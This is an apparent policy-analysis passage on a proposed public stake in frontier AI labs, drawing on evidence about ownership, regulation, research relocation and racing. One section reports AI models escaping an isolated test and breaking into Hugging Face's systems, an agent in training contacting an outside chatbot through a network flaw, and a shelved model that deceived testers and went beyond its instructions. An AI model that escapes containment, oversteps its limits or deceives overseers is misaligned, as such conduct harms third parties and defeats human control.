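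### Nuclear plants that had to earn their income

For decades, most American nuclear reactors belonged to privately owned utilities that charged prices approved by state regulators. When many states opened electricity generation to competition, these utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers, which charged market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

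Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same years. For example, if emergency shutdowns had fallen from two a year to one at the sold reactors, and from two to one and a half at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of half a shutdown a year. The rest of the drop would probably have happened without the sales.

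Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, on measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation exposure. The reactors also produced more electricity.

The likely reason is that accidents and breakdowns became more expensive for the owner. Benson (2019) explains in *Unbundling the Atom* that under rate-of-return regulation, a company's profit depends on the capital it has invested, not on how well it runs its plants. If a reactor stopped, the company could often charge its customers for replacement power. An independent producer that sells power from a 1,000-megawatt reactor at a market price of $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in sales each day the reactor is idle, so it has a strong reason to maintain the equipment.

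Hausman studied a change in profit incentives, not a move from state to private ownership, since American "public utilities" are mostly private companies that serve the public. The result is therefore weak evidence about government ownership and is more relevant to a profit limit like the one on the Bell System.

Several buyers already ran many reactors, and their experience may have contributed as much to the improvement as their incentives did. No American reactor melted down in these years, so the study can't show whether the sales changed the risk of a catastrophe. A nuclear owner loses money from every unplanned shutdown, but federal law limits what it would have to pay for a catastrophe, much as limited liability limits what an AI lab's shareholders could lose.

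### Public and private facilities under the same law

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared government-owned and private facilities using records kept under the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act, which apply to both.

The air pollution sample covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments, mostly local ones, owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. The water sample covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, 89% of them public. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for factors including state, year, past violations, local poverty and facility size.

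| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of clean air rules in a year | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breaches of health rules for drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Sanction after a clean air breach | 1% less likely | No |
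| Fine after a clean air breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking water breach | 3% less likely | No |

The absolute differences are small. Compared with a similar private water utility, a public one would commit about one extra violation of a health rule every 50 years, and about one extra violation of a testing or reporting rule every five or six years. Konisky and Teodoro consider testing and reporting violations a better guide to the effect of ownership because they depend almost entirely on management, while contamination also depends on the local water source. A similar gap in reporting would matter at an AI lab because outsiders learn about most dangerous model behaviour only if the lab tests for it and reports it.

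When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still had more breaches, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008) had earlier studied American water systems and concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the earlier study's detailed results do include several differences by ownership and, allowing for the different methods, broadly agree with their own.

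Public facilities may also have harder jobs. A city hospital often has to treat patients whom private hospitals turn away, and adjusting for local poverty only partly accounts for this. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against treating the study as a simple argument for privatisation, which he said could reduce accountability. He suggested that stronger incentives and more help for public agencies might also work.

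### Railways and coal mines

Britain sold its state railway in the mid-1990s. In 2007, the transport safety researcher Andrew Evans found no evidence that safety after the sale was worse than the earlier trend implied, although four fatal train crashes between 1997 and 2002 had convinced many people that privatisation had made the railway dangerous. He projected the earlier decline in accident rates forward and compared it with the rates after the sale.

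That average does not show the failure at Hatfield in October 2000, when a cracked rail broke under a train and four people died. Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, had known the rail was in poor condition but had not replaced it. Privatisation had also split the railway into about a hundred companies, so the effect of private ownership is hard to separate from that of dividing responsibility for maintenance.

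Evidence from Chinese coal mines appears to favour state ownership. In the early 2000s, small township and village mines, many of them run by private contractors, had several times as many deaths per tonne of coal as the large state-owned mines. But the state mines had better ventilation and more machinery, which a large private mine could also have bought, so the difference may not be due to ownership.

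Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie's *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017) is more informative about regulation. They find that death rates rose when China decentralised control over its mines, and argue that local officials were more likely to collude with mine operators. Local governments also depended on coal for revenue and jobs, so an official could lose more by closing a dangerous mine than by leaving it open, whoever owned it.

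### When the regulator's government owns the company

Konisky and Teodoro explain their results with a theory of how governments enforce rules against themselves. A private company that needs new safety equipment can usually raise its prices or borrow. The manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to approve the spending, and voters may blame those politicians for higher bills. A public body also has less reason to follow the rules, because regulators are less likely to punish it for breaking them.

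Regulators have several reasons to be lenient with public bodies. A fine takes money from the taxpayers whom the regulator is supposed to protect. Regulators can't realistically threaten to close a city's only water supplier, and public bodies have political allies who can overturn a penalty. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, lost in court when it tried to build the Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act. Congress then exempted the dam from the law.

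Konisky and Teodoro's evidence for lenient enforcement is weaker than their evidence on breaches, since only the difference in fines is statistically significant. But public ownership can weaken a penalty even if regulators are not much more lenient, because it changes who pays. If the government fines a fully private AI lab $1 billion, the private owners lose $1 billion. If the public owns half the lab, the private owners lose $500 million, the public fund loses the other $500 million, and the Treasury collects the whole fine. If the state owns the entire lab, the fine only moves money between public accounts.

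The government already has a financial interest in the labs' success through corporate tax. At the 21% federal rate, a 5% stake would raise its claim on a profitable lab's pre-tax earnings to about 25%, and a 50% stake would raise it to about 60%. A small stake would therefore add little to the existing conflict of interest, but the Sanders bill would add a lot. The bill's annual payments would depend on its fund's market value, so a regulator that delayed a dangerous model could reduce the money available for voters.

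The Atomic Energy Commission had this kind of conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the two jobs to separate agencies (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises TVA's reactors as well as private ones, and has fined TVA several times. Accidents still happened under both kinds of owner after the separation. A serious fire broke out at TVA's Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and a privately owned reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979.

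Nuclear weapons plants remained outside that system. The Department of Energy owned them, hired contractors to run them and largely set its own safety rules, often in secret. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the contractor, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The government treated weapons production as urgent, and might treat AI research the same way if it considered a lab essential in a race with China.

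A government can face this conflict without owning a stake. Tokyo Electric Power was a private company when its Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011, but its safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A government that wants its country to lead in AI might also be reluctant to restrain a private lab. Owning a stake in the lab would add to that reluctance, though an independent regulator would reduce it.

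### What an owner can see

Supporters of public ownership reply that an owner can find out things a regulator can't. A director can ask about a problem before any law requires the company to report it, and can question the people who decided to continue. This could have mattered at Railtrack, where the company already held the important information before the accident.

The advantage comes from a seat on the right board, not from owning shares. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. A passive 5% stake would give the public no place in this process. Even a public director on the company's board might miss the most important discussions, because the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's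 board.

Directors are also supposed to keep company secrets. A public director who learned of a dangerous experiment could object in a board meeting, but might not be free to warn the regulator. If the law let directors pass on such information, managers might tell them less.

A government can put people inside a company without owning it. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the Pentagon stations staff in weapons factories. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would similarly place independent examiners inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that assessors embedded in a lab could examine risks that depend on its internal systems and practices. Such examiners would have much of a director's access but no financial reason to want the lab to grow.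 Unlike directors with half the votes, they could not block a budget unless the law gave them that power.

### What OpenAI has done without a public owner

Public ownership would improve safety only if it led labs to do more than they already do. The clearest recent record is that of OpenAI, whose models escaped from a supposedly isolated test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

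OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

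A second escape followed on 20 September, when an AI agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's August rules required staff to pause within 30 minutes if they couldn't rule out a false alarm about a critical security breach. If this alert was in that category, the company missed its own deadline. It then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

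On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was too deceptive in tests and would go beyond its instructions without asking. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company controls its models from training to release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tightened its requirements after the July break-in, and that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

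These decisions show that a lab without a public shareholder will sometimes slow down for safety, though not necessarily enough. OpenAI made the largest changes only after its models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI is also an unusual private company because a nonprofit appoints its directors, and investors with full control might have released the model.

The decisions were voluntary, too. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce any such change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not be responsible for this choice. A law could give the choice to a regulator without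 changing who owns the company. The government has already influenced one release informally. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

The labs' spending on safety is much harder to estimate. In its August announcement, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If that activity took up half of a lab's computing power, monitoring would take up another 10%. This covers only one safeguard and leaves out research on making models behave well in the first place.

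The announcement doesn't give OpenAI's total safety budget or the share of its staff who work on safety. OpenAI made a more specific promise in 2023, when it committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received computing power on that scale, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. Unless labs publish comparable figures every year, it will be hard to tell whether a public shareholder has made them spend more on safety.

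## Would frontier research slow overall, or move elsewhere?

If a public stake led a lab to do less research, the field as a whole would slow by a smaller amount, because other companies could take over some of the work. Suppose the labs that owe a levy do 80% of the world's frontier research and cut it by 15%. Total frontier research would fall by 12% if nobody replaced that work, but by only 8% if other companies took up a third of it. The work could move to smaller firms, to other parts of large companies or to other countries.

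### Avoiding the levy at home

The Sanders bill exempts companies with AI receipts of $200 million a year or less, so a lab could avoid the levy by keeping its sales within that limit. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. But such a lab depends on investors, who would still expect to give up half their gains once its sales exceeded the limit.

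A lab could not avoid the U.S. Senate bill by splitting into several small companies, because the bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control. Five companies with the same owner and receipts of $150 million each would count as one company with $750 million. If researchers left to start five independent companies, each company would get its own $200 million allowance, but sales of that size would not pay for a frontier training run.

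Large companies could more easily keep research out of public ownership. After the forced split, the Treasury would take half of the AI company only, so the parent would want to keep as much research as possible in the rest of its business. A firm that trained models only for its own use, as a hedge fund might to pick shares, could argue that it had no AI sales to count. This could shift research from labs that sell their models to companies that keep them private. However, the bill covers any business with activities "related to" AI services, and the Treasury might decide that this includes an advertising business built on the company's own models.

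Companies could not avoid the tax by delaying the split either. The tax falls due at the 90-day deadline even if the split is unfinished, and a company that underpaid could end up 60% publicly owned instead of 50%. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the huge number of companies that would count as AI companies among the bill's practical problems. Because the bill would cover so many companies, researchers would find few large American technology companies outside the tax.

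### Moving the company abroad

A company owes the levy wherever its researchers work. If Anthropic moved a team from San Francisco to London, it would still owe the Treasury one share for each share it sold. The lab would have to become a foreign company to avoid the levy.

US tax law already treats a foreign company as American if it takes over an American one and the American company's old owners end up with at least 80% of the foreign company's shares. For AI companies, the bill lowers that threshold to more than 50%. The bill also treats the foreign company as American if its executives work mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets or income is there.

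If an American lab worth $100 billion combined with a foreign company worth $60 billion under a new foreign parent, the lab's old owners would hold 62.5% of the group, so it would still owe the tax. With a foreign partner worth $150 billion, they would hold only 40%, but the group would still owe the tax if its executives and a quarter of its staff stayed in California.

The bill makes an exception for a group that does a substantial part of its business in its new home country. The regulations it cites define this as having at least 25% of its staff, pay, assets and income there. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, might pass the test on staff, but perhaps not on assets such as computers. A lab could also sell itself to a foreign buyer for cash and move its management abroad, though the president can block foreign takeovers on national security grounds.

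None of these rules would stop researchers from resigning and joining a lab in another country, or starting one.

### How readily do inventors and research budgets move?

Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, measured how top tax rates affect where inventors live. They followed inventors in eight rich countries using patent records from 1977 to 2000, and focused on the top 1%, ranked by how many patents they had and how often those patents were cited. A country may change its taxes at the same time as its visa rules or university budgets, so they compared these top inventors with slightly less successful ones in the same country and year. Other policies would affect both groups, but the top inventors were more likely to earn enough to pay the top rate.

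When the share of income that top earners keep falls by 1%, the number of foreign star inventors in a country falls by about 1%, but the number of home-grown stars falls by only 0.03%. Raising the top tax rate from 40% to 46%, for example, cuts what people keep by 10%. A country with 1,000 home-grown stars and 200 foreign ones would then lose about 3 of the first group and 20 of the second. Only 4.6% of stars ever move to another country, compared with 0.6% of typical inventors, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Makes an Inventor a Superstar?*

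American AI research relies heavily on foreigners. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 more than half of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees abroad. A researcher who earns $500,000 in salary and $1.5 million in stock would lose 37.5% of their pay if the levy halved the value of the stock and the lab did not make up the loss. At these elasticities, the United States would then lose 37.5% of its foreign stars but only about 1.4% of its American ones.

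That probably overstates how many researchers would leave. Chemists and engineers can find similar work in several countries, but few labs outside the United States have enough computing power for frontier AI research. Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes when their company did much of its research there, as most leading AI labs do in the United States. But employees of multinational companies moved more readily than others, and a foreign government could try to attract researchers, as Denmark did in 1992 with a special tax rate for highly paid foreigners.

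Research budgets seem to move between countries more easily than people do. *Cross-Border Effects of R&D Tax Incentives* (Knoll, Riedel and colleagues, 2021) found that when one country offered more generous tax breaks for research, multinational companies in Europe did more research there and less elsewhere, and their worldwide total hardly rose.

Research moves between American states in much the same way. *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (Wilson, 2009) found that when a state made research 1% cheaper, companies eventually did about 2.5% more of it there. When other states made it 1% cheaper, companies did about 2.5% less in the first state. The two effects cancel, though the net estimate is imprecise. Wilson notes that earlier studies, mostly of the federal tax credit, generally found that research rose by at least 1% when its cost fell by 1%, so national policy can probably still change the total.

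These tax breaks reward research done in a particular place. The Sanders levy would apply to a company wherever it did its research, so moving a team abroad would save nothing. The two studies therefore overstate how much of its own research a lab would relocate. They also don't measure how much research would shift from American companies to foreign rivals, which is the larger worry.

### What keeps a lab in the United States?

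Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, but this does less to keep labs there than it might seem, because researchers can run experiments remotely. A lab that moved its headquarters to London could keep renting machines in Texas, provided the US government allowed it.

Chips give Washington more influence. The government already decides how many of the best American-designed chips China can buy, and it could impose similar limits on a country that offered to host departing labs. It could also stop federal agencies from buying a departed lab's models. The lab would have less trouble keeping private customers, since Mistral and other foreign developers already sell to American companies.

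A lab does not have to be American to raise money in New York. Arm, a British chip designer, is listed on Nasdaq. But the S&P 500 index admits only companies that its managers classify as American, so a lab that left the United States could lose investment from the many funds that buy every company in the index.

An established lab would therefore find it hard to leave. A founder who has not yet signed a lease, won a customer or sold a share could start in another country much more easily. If the levy drove research abroad, it would probably do so mainly by changing where people start new labs.

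### Offshoring and China

Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute think tank, told the news service The Center Square that the tax "could trigger offshoring" or put the remaining companies at a global disadvantage. The Hoover Institution essay likewise warns that such policies may encourage activity to move elsewhere. A week before Sanders introduced his bill, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing that American companies should develop AI "rather than ceding leadership to China".

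The bill's rules on foreign takeovers partly address the claim about offshoring, but not the one about disadvantage, because American labs could stay at home and still find it harder to raise money than their Chinese rivals. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. But a fund that owned half the shares would lose half of whatever value moved to China.

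How much the world's progress slowed would depend on how closely Chinese labs follow American ones. These estimates assume that Chinese labs are about seven months behind when a levy begins, their average lag since 2023, and that they keep advancing at their present speed whatever the Americans do. If the levy cut American progress by 15%, the Chinese labs would catch up in just under four years. If it halved American progress, they would catch up in 14 months. In both cases, the world's best model would then be about seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay would not grow after that, because the Chinese labs would take the lead and their speed would not have changed.

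If Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, a levy on American labs could delay the frontier by seven months at most. If Chinese labs advance mainly by copying American methods, they would slow too, and the delay could keep growing. The steady gap since 2023 fits either explanation. Chinese labs also have far fewer chips, which might make it harder for them to lead than to follow.

The two effects critics predict from the levy, stopping research and sending it abroad, partly offset each other. If all the lost work moved to China, the United States would lose its lead, but the total amount of research worldwide would not fall, and people who want to slow AI down would gain nothing.

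### When labs race for a prize

Companies can also do too much research. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which several firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes the whole prize. Suppose each of *n* labs spends *x* and makes the discovery at an average rate of *h* times a year. Together they make it at the rate *nh*, so the average wait is 1/(*nh*) years. If the prize is worth *W* on the day of the discovery and investors discount future money at a rate *r*, each lab's expected profit is *Wh*/(*nh* + *r*) − *x*.

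The table is based on a prize of $50 billion, a cost of $10 billion per lab, a discovery rate of 0.2 a year and a discount rate of 5%. The levy takes half the prize but covers none of the costs. The value to society is the discounted value of the discovery minus what all the labs spend.

| Labs | Average wait | Profit per lab, no levy | Profit per lab, 50% levy | Value to society if the discovery is worth $50 billion | Value to society if it is worth $500 billion |
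|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | $30.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $30.0 billion | $390.0 billion |
| 2 | 2.5 years | $12.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $24.4 billion | $424.4 billion |
| 3 | 20 months | $5.4 billion | −$2.3 billion | $16.2 billion | $431.5 billion |
| 4 | 15 months | $1.8 billion | −$4.1 billion | $7.1 billion | $430.6 billion |
| 5 | 1 year | −$0.5 billion | −$5.2 billion | −$2.4 billion | $426.2 billion |

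Without a levy, four labs enter, because a fifth would lose money. If the discovery is worth no more than the prize, one lab would have been enough, because a second costs $10 billion and adds only $4.4 billion of value by bringing the discovery forward. The second lab still enters because it can expect to win $22.2 billion of the prize, most of which the first lab would otherwise have won.

With the levy, only two labs enter and the average wait for the discovery doubles. Society gains about $17 billion if the discovery is worth $50 billion, because the labs duplicate less work, but loses about $6 billion if it is worth $500 billion. The levy breaks even when the discovery is worth about $380 billion, nearly eight times the prize.

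In Loury's own model, labs also choose how much to spend, and each spends more than would be best for all of them together because it ignores the damage to its rivals' chances. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition can push research beyond the best level for society. Competition can also make firms work too fast and take too few risks. Some duplication is still useful when nobody knows which attempt will succeed, as *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* points out, but competing firms may duplicate far more than this uncertainty justifies.

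The model fits AI labs only partly, because rivals often match a new AI system within months and share the market. Labs have more reason to race if they believe one breakthrough would give the winner a lasting lead.

### What spills over to other companies

Research also helps companies that did not pay for it, as Arrow argued, and this benefit could outweigh the waste from racing. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) measured both effects among American companies. A company may gain from research by companies that use similar technology, but lose customers when companies with similar products do more research.

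To separate the two effects, they compared how companies' patents were spread across fields of technology and their sales across industries. They scored closeness from 0 to 1. For example, a company with its patents split evenly between two fields scores 0.71 against a company with all its patents in one of them. They also used changes in research tax breaks, which altered how much research companies did for reasons unrelated to their neighbours' success.

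The benefits from shared technology were much larger than the losses to rivals, and the total return to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid for the research. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the work with data on 1,985 companies up to 2015 and estimated that additional research returned 58% to society but only 14% to the company. On these figures, American companies do too little research, and a levy that reduced research would usually be harmful.

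Bloom and colleagues also found that research by smaller firms benefited others less, because these firms tend to work in technological niches. If a levy moved AI research from large labs to start-ups, the public might therefore benefit less even if the amount of research stayed the same. This matters less where the start-ups work on the same methods as the large labs.

An average over American industry may not describe AI labs. Their technology and products are so similar that both effects should be unusually strong, and neither study shows which effect is larger for these labs. The studies also measure gains and losses to companies, so they would miss most of the harm from an accident or a cyberattack. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) finds little consensus even on the size of the ordinary benefits of research.

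### Is a slowdown a loss?

Hoover considers slower innovation harmful because AI labs' investments benefit thousands of other firms and their customers. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down when it threatens jobs, privacy or mental health. His plan relies on the commission's votes, which could in principle stop one dangerous project and leave medical research alone. More expensive capital would stop whichever projects investors liked least, dangerous or not.

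Sanders also needs the industry to grow, because a commission that slowed the labs would probably shrink the fund's payments.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier doubts that the bill would give the public control. He told The Center Square that "tech oligarchs" would stay in charge and that the government would have a conflict of interest as their regulator. He would tax the companies directly and have the government build its own AI as an alternative. His worry about regulation is reasonable, but he seems to underestimate the government's voting power under the bill, which would give the Treasury half of every class of shares, including those that founders use to keep control.

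Some lab leaders also think AI could advance too fast, and in late 2026 they proposed limits on its pace. Such limits could slow labs without making it harder for them to raise money. They might also protect the companies already in the lead, which could therefore benefit from supporting them.

Economists could agree on how much a levy would slow research and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Suppose it would delay the frontier by seven months, and each year of delay costs the world $1 trillion in lost benefits. The delay would then cost about $580 billion. If the extra time for safety work cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one percentage point, it would save $1 trillion on average, and the levy would be worthwhile. If it cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save $100 billion, and the levy would be a mistake. And if the seven months were lost because Chinese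 labs had caught up, the closer race might make a disaster more likely as well as delaying the benefits.
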